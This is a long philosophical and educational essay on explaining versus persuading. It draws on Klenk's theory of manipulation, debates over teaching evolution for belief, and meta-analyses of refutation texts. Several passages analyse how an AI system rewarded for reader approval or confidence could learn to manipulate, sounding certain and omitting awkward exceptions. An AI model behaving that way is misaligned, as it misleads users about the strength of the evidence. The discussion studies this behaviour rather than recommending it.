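The philosopher Michael Klenk has a theory of manipulation that is close to premise 3, because it also depends on what someone would have done in other circumstances. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, says that a person is trying to manipulate someone exactly when two conditions hold:

(a) the person uses some method to get the other to act, think or feel a certain way, and

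(b) the person doesn't care whether that method shows the other any good reasons for it.

Roughly, a manipulator would have used the same method even if it had shown you no reasons. Klenk first called this "careless" influence, but later changed the word to "indifferent" because manipulators often plan carefully.

The main rival view, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) defend in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, is that manipulation is hidden influence. One counterexample is an estate agent who bakes cookies before showing a house. The buyers may know exactly why the house smells good, but the agent is still manipulating them. If manipulation had to be hidden, victims could also end it just by noticing it, which Klenk thinks puts the burden of stopping it on the wrong people.

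On Klenk's theory, you can't tell from the words alone whether someone is manipulating you. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) points out that "You promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or of a harmless conversation. Even excellent arguments can be manipulative. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) discusses the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because they are the most promising way to win. Klenk thinks this politician is still acting manipulatively. By the same reasoning, a persuader rewarded only for the reader's confidence also acts manipulatively, even when it truthfully reports four successful trials.

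On this theory, persuasion doesn't have to be manipulative. An advocate may want you to reach a certain conclusion and choose arguments because they show you good reasons for it. If the advocate would rather fail to persuade you than trick you, condition (b) isn't met.

The theory also exposes a gap in the accuracy objective, whose formula has no term for reasons either. A reporter could bring a reader to 0.80 by laying out the trial results or by saying "80 percent" in a doctor's tone, and would earn the same reward either way. If it chooses whichever works better, it is manipulating the reader into an accurate belief. An understanding objective is safer, but only to the extent that its test covers reasons. The three questions about the liver enzyme test whether a reader knows how the drug is supposed to work, but not whether the reader knows why anyone should believe the company's account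 of it.

One objection is that far too much now counts as manipulation, including a good deal of ordinary selling. Klenk accepts this but denies that manipulation is always wrong, since parents often steer small children without giving them reasons. The 2024 paper on generative AI treats the objection as more serious, because if every such system turned out to be manipulative, the word would no longer separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. Klenk suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A discrepancy would be a sign of indifference. But this comparison misses Gorin's politician, whose speeches may be exactly the ones an honest candidate would give. To detect the manipulation, you would have to see whether the speeches change for voters who respond better to something other than good arguments.

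### Four cases

Suppose a teacher sincerely believes that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun, and teaches this so that pupils will understand the seasons. The pupils may understand the teacher's account, but they won't understand the seasons from it. Then a pupil mentions that Australia has summer in January. If the teacher looks into it and changes the lesson, the objective was understanding, and the teacher tried to explain something but got it wrong. If the teacher tells the class not to worry about Australia, the lesson starts to look like advocacy. The original lesson was wrong in both cases, so its being wrong can't be what separates them. Siegel, whom Lang (2009) cites on this point, also holds that what is taught need not be true for a teacher to avoid the charge of indoctrination.

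Suppose an advocate for the drug company finds that doctors trust the drug more if they know how it works, so the advocate writes a complete and accurate account of the enzyme. Any doctor who reads it can answer all three test questions, so the text is an excellent explanation even though the advocate wrote it to persuade. Later the company discovers that the enzyme becomes scarcer with age. A teacher would add this, but the advocate leaves it out. Doctors who read the original version lost nothing by it, but they were wrong if they took its completeness as a sign that the next version would also be complete.

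A model that comes to persuade readers without anyone intending it is harder to classify. Suppose its developer rewards explanations that readers rate highly. If readers give higher ratings to answers that leave them feeling sure, training will favour answers that sound certain and leave out awkward exceptions. Klenk describes something similar in web design, where software tests several versions of a page and automatically adopts the most effective one, which may contain a manipulative trick that the site's owner never asked for.

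Strictly, this model's objective is approval rather than a target belief, because nobody fixed a claim in advance. But whatever it concludes, its writing makes readers more confident than the evidence warrants. Nobody could have predicted this from the reward alone, without knowing what readers like. So premise 2 is true only if "the objective" includes what training favoured in practice as well as what the developer wrote down. On that reading, the model is persuading people, although not of any conclusion fixed in advance. The three objectives defined earlier therefore don't cover every way a system can end up persuading.

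In the last case, the model stays the same and its instructions change. A developer trains it without favouring any conclusion about heating, and a shop then tells it to persuade customers to buy heat pumps. With different instructions, the same model could explain heat pumps to a student. The model alone can't be classed as an explainer or a persuader, because the objective depends on the model and its instructions together.

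A shrewder shop wouldn't mention persuasion. It would ask the model to explain heat pumps clearly, but give it only documents about how they perform in mild weather. The model would leave out nothing in them, and the shop would have done the persuading by choosing the documents. A tester who examined only the model would find nothing wrong. *Indoctrination and social context* (2017) makes the related point that several people with authority in a school may together make students closed-minded, so it isn't enough to study one teacher and one pupil.

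### Three objections

You might object that a text either explains something or doesn't, wherever it came from. If a monkey at a typewriter had typed the passage about the seasons, you could still learn from it why Canada has winter. Hempel's conditions for an explanation concern laws, facts and logic, and Salmon's correction adds causes, but neither includes the writer's aim. This objection challenges premise 3, and it is right about explanations. The thesis has to give up any claim about which texts are explanations, and no objective can turn a bad explanation into a good one.

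But explaining is something a person or system does. The monkey produced an explanation without explaining anything, and the drug company's advocate produced one while persuading. A model trained only to predict the next word is much like the monkey. The thesis therefore still holds as a claim about the activity of explaining, rather than about the explanation produced.

A different objection accepts premise 1 but uses it to argue against the conclusion. Readers see only the text, so two identical texts will have the same effect on the same reader. Why should it matter what the system would have written in some other situation? This objection also challenges premise 3, on the grounds that it makes explaining depend on texts that nobody reads.

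However, the same words can justify different conclusions depending on how someone chose them. If someone runs four trials and reports three successes, the report justifies less confidence if they hide failures than if the fourth trial is still running. Learners in Shafto and colleagues' rectangle game likewise inferred more from the points when they thought a teacher had chosen them. Readers who can't find out a system's objective can't make this kind of adjustment, which is a good reason to tell them the objective.

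The objection does succeed when readers can check everything for themselves. If you can follow every step of a mathematical proof, you can judge its validity without knowing who wrote it or why. People who ask a chatbot about a drug can rarely do this. They usually have to trust that the answer leaves out nothing important, so the objection does not weaken the thesis in their case.

Finally, some people will say that a model has no intentions and so can neither explain nor persuade. Most definitions of persuasion, including the one McKenna uses, require an intention. If only beings with intentions can explain or persuade, then premise 3 is false of language models, whatever their outputs look like.

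Klenk's solution is to look at function. Some websites make it easy to subscribe and hard to cancel. The function of this design is to keep people paying, which explains why the site has it even if no designer set out to trap anyone. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, Klenk counts such influence as non-accidental but not necessarily intentional. A training reward can explain a model's overconfident answers in the same way. Anyone who reserves "persuade" for beings with intentions can use another word for what the model does without changing the argument.

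Blame is harder to assign when a model gives the explanation. We can blame the drug company's advocate for leaving out the effect of age, because the advocate knew about it and knew why it mattered. If a model leaves it out, the people to ask are those who chose its reward, instructions and documents. If the reward was approval, perhaps none of them meant to persuade anyone.

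## Whether teachers should aim at belief

Explaining and persuading may be different activities, but it may still be right for a good teacher to do both. Biology teachers must decide whether to persuade whenever a student says, "I understand evolution, but I don't believe it." Suppose she does understand it. She can explain how mutation and natural selection produce new species, predict what would happen to mice on an island with no predators, and describe the fossil evidence, so she passes Siegel's test of understanding. But she thinks God made each species separately, a few thousand years ago. Some science educators would say her teacher has done enough, while others would say the most important part is still missing.

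### The case for stopping at understanding

In *Knowledge, beliefs and pedagogy* (2016), Taber, a professor of science education at Cambridge, goes further than most people on the first side. He thinks good science teaching should actively discourage belief in the theories it covers.

Physicists once took Newton's mechanics to be a true description of the universe. Einstein's work showed that it was a model that fails under some conditions, although it was still good enough to get people to the Moon and back. Taber concludes from this that every theory is a conjecture that has survived testing so far, and that students should learn to treat it as one. This would also make later lessons easier. Chemistry students often learn that bonds are either ionic or covalent, and their teachers then have to talk them out of it before teaching metallic bonds. Teachers could avoid this by presenting the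 two types as useful models from the start.

Taber compares the teacher to a tour guide, an image from Lisa Borgerding's research on evolution lessons in a rural American school. The teacher shows students how evolutionary thinking works and why so many scientists think that way, but doesn't ask them to adopt it. Taber doesn't object if some students later commit to the theory of their own accord, provided they remember that it could be revised. The only thing Taber wants students to believe in is the scientific approach itself, as the best way to develop accounts of nature.

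However, a belief can be open to revision. A pupil can be 99 percent confident that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons and remain willing to change her mind. Taber's argument counts against certainty, and Taber allows that we might reasonably treat some theories as almost certain. One of Taber's examples of a strange idea that students meet in science lessons is that the Earth isn't closer to the Sun in summer. A teacher who discouraged pupils from believing this would make their beliefs less accurate. Taber also acknowledges a practical problem: when younger students hear that a theory is uncertain, they may dismiss it as somebody's guess. The argument works best for models that scientists already know are wrong in detail, such as the atom as a tiny solar system.

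Laats and Siegel (2016), in *Teaching Evolution Isn't About Changing Beliefs*, argue for stopping at understanding for a different reason, respect for families who disagree. They think creationists are wrong about the age of the Earth but right that public schools shouldn't subject their children to hostile religious indoctrination. In a lecture the following year, Siegel borrowed an example from Laats, a historian of education. Most people see nothing religious in a ham and cheese sandwich, but some students would have religious grounds for objecting if a school made them eat one. American schools have often overlooked such objections. They cut Native American students' hair and thought of it as hygiene, and they made Catholic children read anti-Catholic texts. Siegel thinks teachers should make sure students understand the theory and its evidence, then let them judge it. In his view, anyone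 who tries to shape students' beliefs directly is acting like an indoctrinator.

Siegel still expects most students to end up believing what they learn. Students who grasp why closed systems become more disordered over time normally come to believe that they do. For the exceptions, Siegel distinguishes two claims:

- According to evolutionary theory, new species typically form where populations are geographically isolated.
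- New species typically form where populations are geographically isolated.

A student who understands evolution without believing it knows the first claim and rejects the second. Siegel counts this as a success, as long as the student also recognizes that evolution is the best scientific account of the evidence.

Chakravartty (2025) argues for a third option, acceptance, in *Aims of Science Education in Light of Ideological Resistance and Epistemic Dissensus*. Most adults never study science systematically after school, yet their societies need to use it against pandemics and climate change. Chakravartty therefore wants an aim that encourages people to use science and that teachers can realistically achieve. Belief isn't a realistic aim, because some students have loyalties that no evidence will shift. Experts also disagree about what to believe. Some philosophers of science think we should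 believe theories' claims about observable things but not their claims about electrons. A teacher who knows about this dispute but presents the existence of electrons as certain would meet one of the criteria for indoctrination. Acceptance leaves students free to believe a theory but doesn't require them to.

This works well for the philosophers. Someone who doubts that electrons exist can still use electron theory to design a circuit. It is less clear that it works for people who reject science out of loyalty to a group. Accepting climate science means using it as a premise in deciding what to do, and many of these people may object to exactly that. Acceptance could then be as hard to achieve as belief.

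### The case for aiming at belief

In 1997 the science educator Brian Alters proposed that teachers should aim for students to believe in evolution. Nobody accuses teachers of proselytizing when they change a student's mind about whether arsenic is healthy to eat, and Alters thought the same should go for evolution. The arsenic example is strong because a student who could explain what arsenic does to the body "according to toxicologists", but thought it was good for her, would be in danger. It would be strange to call her lessons a success.

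Robert Cooper replied in the National Center for Science Education's *The Goal of Evolution Instruction* (2001). He thought that more evidence alone wouldn't convince students whose worldview evolution contradicts. If the teacher insists that evolution is a fact, he argued, these students will hear preaching and get a false picture of how scientists reach conclusions. Cooper called Alters's aim noble but possibly unachievable, and thought it mattered more that students understand how science works. This is a good argument against one way of teaching, but it doesn't show that a student who ends up disbelieving has done as well as one who ends up believing for good reasons.

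The philosopher Alvin Goldman holds that the goal of education is true belief, which would support Alters. On this view, the student who understands evolution but rejects it still has a false belief about the history of life, which her lessons did not correct.

One worry is that, by this principle, a student who believes in evolution only because a teacher said so seems to do as well as one who has worked through the evidence. A defender can answer that the second student gains many more true beliefs, for example about why insects become resistant to pesticides. A more serious worry is that the principle can favour hiding information. Interfering with people's inquiry without their consent, for the sake of their own knowledge, is called "epistemic paternalism". Chakravartty notes that recent discussions of it often draw on Goldman's 1991 work about legal practices of admitting and withholding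 information. A judge might keep gossip from a jury because it would mislead them. By the same reasoning, a biology teacher might skip a puzzling fossil that would lead some students to a false conclusion. If true belief were the only goal, that would be good teaching, and so would hiding the failed trial of a drug that works.

Smith and Siegel used to oppose aiming at belief but now defend it. In *Must Evolution Education that Aims at Belief Be Indoctrinating?* (2019), they argue that a teacher can aim for students to believe in evolution without indoctrinating them. In 2004 they had held that belief might be desirable, but that teachers didn't need to make it an explicit aim and shouldn't. They expected understanding to lead to belief in most cases, and to guide what students did. If a student understood evolution and still rejected it, they wanted her to believe at least that it was the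 best current scientific account. By 2016 they thought biology teachers should try to bring students to believe, because of the evidence, that evolutionary theory is at least approximately true. They still advised teachers to avoid the word "believe", which many people associate with faith.

The main reason for the change seems to be that belief affects action. In the 2019 paper, Smith and Siegel say that changing beliefs is valuable at least partly because belief is more likely than understanding alone to lead people to act. For example, a farmer who can explain how insects are supposed to evolve resistance, but doesn't think they do, has little reason to alternate pesticides. Smith and Siegel treat this link as an assumption. Chakravartty would presumably say that the farmer only needs to accept the theory. That may be true of a farmer who is unsure about it, but one who is convinced it's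 false would need some other reason to plan around it.

Smith and Siegel also had to answer other writers who had argued that teaching for belief always indoctrinates but is sometimes "warranted". They reply that using "indoctrination" this way would take away the word's negative meaning, and they describe a way of teaching for belief that they think isn't indoctrination. The important words in their 2016 position are "because of the evidence". Unlike Snook's indoctrinator, a teacher who follows Smith and Siegel would have to stop teaching evolution as true if the evidence turned against it.

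Siegel doesn't seem to have completely abandoned the earlier view. The 2017 lecture, which draws on joint work with Smith, says that students should not be expected to believe evolution. That fits with the 2016 paper if teachers may hope to convince students but may not require belief. But the lecture also says that teachers shouldn't see changing students' beliefs as their task, which is harder to reconcile with the paper.

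Some educational psychologists describe teaching itself as a form of persuasion. *Persuasion as a dynamic, multidimensional process*, for example, defines persuasion as an interactive process in which a message alters people's perspectives by changing their knowledge, beliefs or interests. By this definition, a teacher who teaches pupils something new about the planets has persuaded them, even if they had no opinion to change. The definition doesn't require the teacher to favour any particular conclusion, so someone could agree that all teaching is persuasion and still aim only at understanding.

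### Do belief and understanding come apart?

This approach led researchers to measure knowledge and belief separately. In *Teaching as Persuasion*, Alexander, Fives and colleagues (2002) tested lessons about Galileo on sixth and seventh graders (roughly 11 to 13 years old). The lessons focused on the public controversy over Galileo's discoveries and their personal consequences for him. Teachers led the lessons in some classrooms and students led them in others. The students' knowledge, beliefs and interest all differed significantly from those of students in other science classes.

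The teacher-led lessons changed students' knowledge more, but the student-led lessons had more effect on their beliefs. A school that tested knowledge would therefore have chosen a different format from one that asked students what they believed. The study compared classrooms, which can differ in many ways besides who leads the lesson. Knowing about Galileo's life and discoveries also falls short of understanding, since a student can remember that Galileo saw moons around Jupiter without understanding why it mattered.

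The best-known evidence about evolution comes from *Climate Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, in which the Yale law and psychology professor Dan Kahan says that whether people say they believe in evolution doesn't correlate with whether they understand natural selection, random mutation and genetic variation. He bases this on earlier studies by other researchers, one of which found that few college biology students could explain these ideas properly, whether or not they believed in evolution.

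In his own survey, Kahan gave about 2,000 American adults a broader test, with 18 questions on scientific facts, numeracy and reasoning. He also asked them whether it was true that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. Among people with average test scores, a relatively non-religious person had about an 80 percent chance of answering "true", and a relatively religious person had about a 30 percent chance. Non-religious people were more likely to answer "true" if they had higher scores, but religious people weren't. At around the 98th percentile, people had a 70 percent chance of solving a very hard probability problem about cancer screening, but religious people at that level had only about a 25 percent chance of saying that humans evolved.

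Kahan then added "According to the theory of evolution" to the start of the statement. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, reports that 55 percent of people answered "true" to the original wording and 81 percent to the new one. Most of the gap between religious and non-religious people disappeared. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, had already used the same two wordings on separate halves of its 2012 sample, according to the National Center for Science Education's *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014*.

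The two wordings match Siegel's two claims about species. The 26-point difference suggests that about a quarter of American adults know the theory's account of human origins but won't say it's true. It doesn't show that 81 percent of them understand evolution, because they may know only that, according to the theory, humans came from other animals. Kahan admits that the reworded question may be too easy.

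Another change of wording makes the result harder to interpret. The National Science Board's *Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions* (2018) reports that more people answer correctly when the question is about elephants instead of humans. Science News Explores' *U.S. grasp of science is improving* gives the figures as three-quarters for elephants and half for humans. The elephant question didn't mention what any theory says, so these people were giving their own view. Many of those who deny that humans evolved apparently believe that elephants did, which suggests they reject what the theory says about people rather than the whole theory.

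Kahan also cites classroom research by Anton Lawson and William Worsnop, in which the students who reasoned best learned the most about evolution, but learning about it didn't make those who had rejected it any more likely to believe it. Lawson and Worsnop advise teachers not to try to change such beliefs directly, and Kahan adds that making belief a goal may cause students to learn less. If so, that would be the best practical argument for stopping at understanding, because a teacher who aimed at both might achieve neither. But the teaching Lawson and Worsnop recommend, in which students compare hypotheses and evidence, is much like the teaching they had used, so their results don't show what would have happened in a class that openly aimed at belief.

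Siegel gives an example that doesn't involve religion. Some physics students pass exams on Newton's first law, but in psychology experiments they still expect objects to go in whatever direction someone pushes them. Siegel takes this as a case of understanding without belief. It could equally be poor understanding, because the students can't apply the law to a new situation, which is part of Siegel's own test of understanding.

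Other evidence suggests that understanding and belief usually go together. Among Kahan's non-religious respondents, belief in evolution rose with science comprehension. Americans who do better on detailed tests of evolutionary knowledge are more likely to accept evolution than others of similar religion and politics. These findings don't show which comes first, since people who already accept a theory may be more willing to learn about it. In *Persuasion as a dynamic, multidimensional process*, undergraduates' knowledge, beliefs and interest all changed when they read three persuasive articles from the popular press.

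Understanding and belief seem to diverge mainly when a conclusion threatens a group that someone belongs to. Kahan found the same pattern with climate change. Among people with average science comprehension, a liberal Democrat had an 80 percent chance of saying that humans are causing global warming, and a conservative Republican had a 20 percent chance. Among people one standard deviation above average, the figures were 90 percent and 15 percent. A clear explanation of the greenhouse effect might therefore improve everyone's understanding without bringing their beliefs closer together.

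### What this means for choosing an objective

Taber's position seems to call for an understanding objective. But a developer who took the part about discouraging belief literally would reward a system for lowering readers' confidence, which is a target-belief objective with doubt as the target. The system would try to make people less sure that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons, whatever the evidence. A better way to follow Taber would be to add questions to the comprehension test about where a scientific model stops working and how strong the evidence for it is.

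Laats and Siegel's position fits the understanding objective more easily. The student who rejects evolution could still get full marks, like the reader who distrusted the drug company. The test would also need to measure accuracy to a small extent, because Siegel wants the student to recognize that evolution is the best scientific account. That is a belief about the evidence, so a developer can check it without asking what she thinks about the origin of species.

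None of the three objectives measures the acceptance Chakravartty wants. A developer could test for it by asking readers to decide something, such as how a farmer should use pesticides, and seeing whether they rely on the theory. But a system rewarded whenever readers made the "right" decision might learn to push them toward it, which would still be persuasion, aimed at an action instead of a belief.

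Goldman's goal corresponds to the accuracy objective, as long as the developer uses a proper scoring rule such as squared error. The system could still hide a fact that would mislead people.

Smith and Siegel's later view requires both accuracy and understanding. A reader who scores well on both might still believe the conclusion because the system sounds authoritative rather than because of the evidence. To check for this, a tester could ask readers how confident they would be if half of the evidence turned out to be faulty. Readers who believe because of the evidence should say they would be less confident.

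Nobody in this debate defends a pure target-belief objective. Alters wanted students to believe in evolution because the evidence supports it, not regardless of the evidence. But evolution is so well supported that a system with a pure target-belief objective might write much the same lessons as one trained for accuracy, as happened when all four drug trials succeeded.

Kahan's findings point to a risk in measuring any kind of belief. If people answer a question about evolution partly to show which group they belong to, a system rewarded for changing their answers may learn to appeal to their loyalties. Adding "according to the theory" to the question avoids much of this problem, but the question then no longer measures whether they believe the theory.

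The choice also depends on what readers will do with the answer. The student who rejects evolution can still pass her biology exam and go on to study the subject, and her teacher has good reasons to leave the final judgement to her. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a mushroom is poisonous needs to believe the right answer, because being able to explain how the toxin works won't protect her if she eats a poisonous mushroom anyway.

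## How refutation texts change beliefs

Many pupils come to a lesson on the seasons believing that summer happens because the Earth is closest to the Sun. Psychologists call this kind of inaccurate prior belief a misconception. If the teacher explains the tilt of the Earth's axis but never mentions distance, pupils may remember the tilt for the exam and still keep their old explanation.

Teachers can try to prevent this with a refutation text. The writer states a common misconception, says it is wrong and explains the correct view. Sinatra and Broughton, in *Bridging Reading Comprehension and Conceptual Change in Science Education*, call such texts "persuasive in nature", because the writer tries to convince readers of the scientific view. But teachers use them to teach, and researchers often call the result learning. In a typical experiment, some people read a refutation text and others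 read a plain explanation of the same facts. The difference between the groups shows the effect of adding a few sentences that target the misconception.

### When people give up an idea

Learning often just adds facts to what someone knows. Conceptual change is harder because it restructures ideas the person already has. Young children have good reasons to think the Earth is flat, because the ground looks flat and things fall off a ball when it turns. Sinatra and Broughton describe how some children who learn at school that the Earth is round conclude that it is round like a pancake. These children could correctly answer a quiz question about whether the Earth is round, but they still think it is flat.

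In 1982 George Posner and colleagues set out four conditions for conceptual change. Applied to the seasons, they are:

- The learner is dissatisfied with the old idea. For example, a pupil realizes that distance can't explain why Australia has summer in January.
- The new idea is intelligible. The pupil can follow how a tilted axis changes the angle of the sunlight.
- The new idea is plausible. The pupil thinks it could well be true.
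- The new idea is fruitful. The pupil can use it to explain other things, such as why the Sun never sets during an Arctic summer.

Posner's conditions for conceptual change require both understanding and belief. The student of Ptolemy understands the theory but doesn't find it plausible. A pupil who takes the teacher's word about the tilt finds it plausible but may not be able to follow the explanation. Neither has gone through conceptual change. A teacher who brings about conceptual change has therefore changed what pupils believe as well as what they can explain.

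In *Thirty years of conceptual change research in biology*, Aleknavičiūtė, Lehtinen and Södervik (2023) reviewed 96 papers and found that researchers cited Posner's theory more often than any other. They also point out that the theory lists the conditions for a change of mind without describing the mental process behind it.

Posner's learner is much like a scientist who drops a theory when new evidence undermines it. Later researchers called this "cold" conceptual change and argued that feelings and other people matter too. Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, give the example of someone who looks at the evidence on climate change again because a respected friend has changed their mind. Someone who dislikes scientists may be less willing to do so. In Janice Dole and Gale Sinatra's 1998 model, emotions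 and attitudes can help or hinder the change, and a key predictor of it is how actively people engage with the new information. Even a clear explanation can therefore fail because of how the reader feels about the subject or the source. Sinatra and Broughton report that strong feelings can get in the way even in a lesson on whether Pluto is a planet.

### How the old idea and the new one compete

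The Knowledge Revision Components framework, which Panayiota Kendeou and Edward O'Brien set out in 2014, tries to supply the missing mental process. It explains a change of mind in terms of memory:

1. Once an idea has entered long-term memory, it stays there. No lesson can delete the idea that summer comes when the Earth is near the Sun.
2. Reading brings related memories back to mind automatically, including wrong ones.
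3. The misconception and the correct explanation have to be active at the same time, because only then can the reader compare them. People can keep only a few ideas in mind at once, so the two should be close together in the text.
4. The reader connects the new information with the old.
5. The two ideas then compete for activation. The reader has revised the misconception when the correct idea wins, and a coherent account of causes helps it to win.

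A refutation text fits these steps well. It states the misconception, which reactivates it, and then immediately gives the correct explanation. A plain expository text gives only the correct explanation, so the third step may not happen.

According to the framework, a misconception remains in memory after a reader stops believing it. Asterhan and Resnick (2019), in *Refutation texts and argumentation for conceptual change*, cite evidence that even experts have to inhibit intuitive wrong answers. If so, a reader who has accepted the correct idea can still fall back on the old one when it comes to mind more easily.

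Some of the evidence for the third step comes from reading times. People slow down when a sentence clashes with something they remember. For example, they take longer to read that a character ordered a cheeseburger if they learned earlier that she was a vegetarian. In 2007 Kendeou and Paul van den Broek applied this idea to texts on Newton's laws of motion. People with misconceptions read the refutation text more slowly than people without them. Among people with misconceptions, those who read the refutation text were also more likely to notice the conflict and try to resolve it than those who read an expository text.

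However, Sinatra, Broughton and a colleague found the opposite effect on reading speed in a study about the seasons. Undergraduates read the refutation sentences faster than the matching sentences in a plain text, and in interviews they described the refutation as interesting or shocking. An eye-tracking experiment by Ariasi and Mason, which Sinatra and Broughton review, may explain the discrepancy. Readers in that experiment also read the refutation quickly the first time, but then spent longer rereading the scientific explanation. A contradiction seems to make people read the explanation more carefully, whether or not it slows them down at first.

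Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues describe a genetics text that included both the misconceptions and the scientific ideas but didn't explicitly contrast them. It did not produce conceptual change, which also fits the framework. Putting a wrong idea and a right one in the same text may not be enough if readers have to notice the conflict themselves.

### Two texts on the seasons

The following refutation text becomes a plain expository text if you remove the first three sentences:

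> (1) Many people think that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. (2) That is wrong. (3) If distance caused the seasons, Canada and Australia would have summer at the same time. (4) The seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis. (5) In June the northern half of the planet leans toward the Sun, so the sunlight there is steeper and the days are longer. (6) The southern half leans away, so Australia has winter.

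| Sentence | What it does for belief | What it does for understanding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brings the misconception to mind | Nothing directly |
| 2 | Lowers confidence in the misconception, on the writer's word | Nothing directly |
| 3 | Gives a reason to reject the misconception | Shows what would follow if distance were the cause |
| 4 | States the claim that the reader should believe | Names the cause |
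| 5 | Makes the claim more plausible | Explains how the cause works |
| 6 | Adds a fact that fits the claim | Applies the explanation to another case |

Sentences 1 and 2 can affect how well a reader understands the rest, even though they don't explain the seasons. A reader who believes the distance theory could take "leans toward the Sun" to mean that the northern half gets warmer because it gets closer. The plain text would then seem to confirm the misconception. Asterhan and Resnick cite findings that readers with misconceptions draw more wrong conclusions from expository texts, because they fit new information into what they already believe. Telling readers at the start that distance isn't the cause makes this mistake less likely.

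Some refutation texts contain no explanation. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) gives a three-sentence example about the peregrine falcon. Many people believe the bird is on the United States' list of endangered and threatened species, but this isn't true, because the last subspecies came off the list in 1999. Readers who accept this replace a false belief with a true one without learning why the falcon was in danger or how it recovered.

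### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Researchers in this field report results as an effect size called g. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If g is 0.4 and the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above about 66 percent of the other group.

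Schroeder and Kucera combined 44 comparisons involving 3,869 people and found an average advantage of g = 0.41 for refutation texts. Only five of the comparisons favoured the other text or activity. Refutation texts are often longer than the comparison texts, but the extra length doesn't seem to explain the advantage, which was g = 0.45 where the lengths differed by less than 10 percent.

Danielson and colleagues included more studies, from 71 articles (18 of them unpublished) with 294 effect sizes and 10,265 participants. The table gives their results for scores after reading. A positive number means that people who read the refutation text scored higher on that outcome.

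| Outcome | Studies | Effect size (g) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 67 | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.47 |
| Inaccurate beliefs | 10 | −0.38 | −0.55 to −0.21 |
| Positive attitudes | 7 | 0.08 | −0.12 to 0.28 |
| Positive emotions | 7 | 0.24 | −0.33 to 0.82 |
| Negative emotions | 7 | −0.04 | −0.32 to 0.23 |

The effects on beliefs were similar when the researchers calculated the change in people's scores from a test before the reading (0.36 for accurate beliefs and −0.31 for inaccurate ones). The effects on attitudes and emotions weren't statistically significant. Single studies have found shifts in attitude, including one on genetically modified food, but the pooled figure, from only seven studies, is consistent with a small effect or none.

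Danielson and colleagues also tested 26 moderators, which are features of the texts, readers or experiments that might make the effect larger or smaller. These included the subject, the reader's level of education and how well the sentences connected to one another. None made a significant difference.

Refutation texts work on average, but a particular text might do nothing or even do worse than a plain one, and nobody can yet predict which texts will fail. The results for accurate beliefs varied a good deal from study to study, and Danielson and colleagues would expect a new study's effect to fall between −0.53 and 1.26. They acknowledge that they may have had too few studies to detect some of the moderators.

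The average may also be a little high, because researchers are more likely to publish successful experiments. Schroeder and Kucera's estimate fell from 0.41 to 0.28 when they statistically adjusted for missing studies. The effect was 0.45 in journal articles but only 0.11 in dissertations. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues looked at many ways of teaching for conceptual change in biology, including refutation texts, and found an average effect of 1.10 in small studies but 0.27 in large ones. However, Danielson and colleagues found little sign of publication bias, and the effect was 0.31 in the unpublished studies they included. About 0.3 is therefore a cautious estimate of the average effect. That is a useful gain from a few extra sentences, although many readers remain unconvinced.

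### Two weeks later

In *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, Mason and Geller came close to testing the effect of adding or removing the sentences that target a belief. They wrote a refutation text and an expository text about each of six scientific misconceptions. The two texts were almost identical, except that the expository one lacked the statement in the first paragraph that refuted the misconception. Each of the 95 undergraduates read three texts of each kind, all on different topics. Before reading, immediately afterwards and two weeks later, the students judged whether each misconception was true.

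| Text | Called the misconception true before reading | Immediately after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Expository | 66% | 40% | 45% |

Students who read the expository texts agreed with the misconceptions less afterward, by 26 percentage points, even though the texts never mentioned them. The experiment didn't test students on misconceptions about topics they hadn't read about, so some of this drop might have come from answering the same questions twice. The drop still fits the earlier finding that explanations raise confidence in what they explain. When the texts included a refutation, agreement fell by 40 points, and most of that change lasted for two weeks.

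Students who found a text more surprising were more likely to give up the misconception. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds of giving it up by about 2.9 immediately after reading and 1.9 two weeks later. Confusion didn't predict any change. Mason and Geller suggest that surprise makes people pay more attention to the correct information, so they remember it better. But the students rated their surprise after reading, so some may have been surprised because they had already changed their minds.

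Results from other studies differ on how long the effect lasts. In one that Danielson and colleagues describe, teachers, speech pathologists and others who read refutations of myths about autism did better at first, but the benefit later faded. In another, the advantage remained six months after the lesson. Schroeder and Kucera found no significant difference between immediate and delayed tests, although only two of their comparisons went beyond a month. If the framework is right that old ideas stay in memory, we should expect some relapse.

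### Criticisms and replies

In 2021 Zengilowski and colleagues published a critical review of this research. They objected that about half of the articles they reviewed covered only a few topics, such as Newtonian physics, evolution and vaccines. Most studies also used a single text on a single topic, so a good result could have come from how well that text was written.

Mason and Geller partly addressed this by using six topics, and found that the advantage of refutation didn't differ significantly across them. Danielson and colleagues compared whole disciplines and also found no significant difference, with effects ranging from 0.34 in social science to 0.54 in physics. They expected weaker effects on controversial topics but found 0.46 for those and 0.39 for the rest. However, their controversial group included zoology and cognitive psychology along with climate change and evolution, so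 the comparison provides little evidence about what happens when a correction threatens someone's religion or politics.

Another criticism is that people in these studies usually take a test before reading. A question about whether the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer may bring the misconception to mind, which the refutation is supposed to do. Zengilowski and colleagues found that only 14 percent of the articles they reviewed had no such test. Results from studies with a test may not apply to someone who asks a chatbot about the seasons without taking one first.

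Danielson and colleagues separated the effect of the pretest from the effect of the text by giving the pretest to only half of the readers of each text (a Solomon four-group design). Readers who took the pretest did have an advantage, but readers of refutation texts still did better than readers of expository texts. This suggests that the pretest alone doesn't explain the benefit of refutation texts, although it is only one experiment.

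Refutations might also backfire and strengthen the beliefs they target. Researchers have proposed three ways this could happen:

- A long list of counterarguments might overwhelm the reader.
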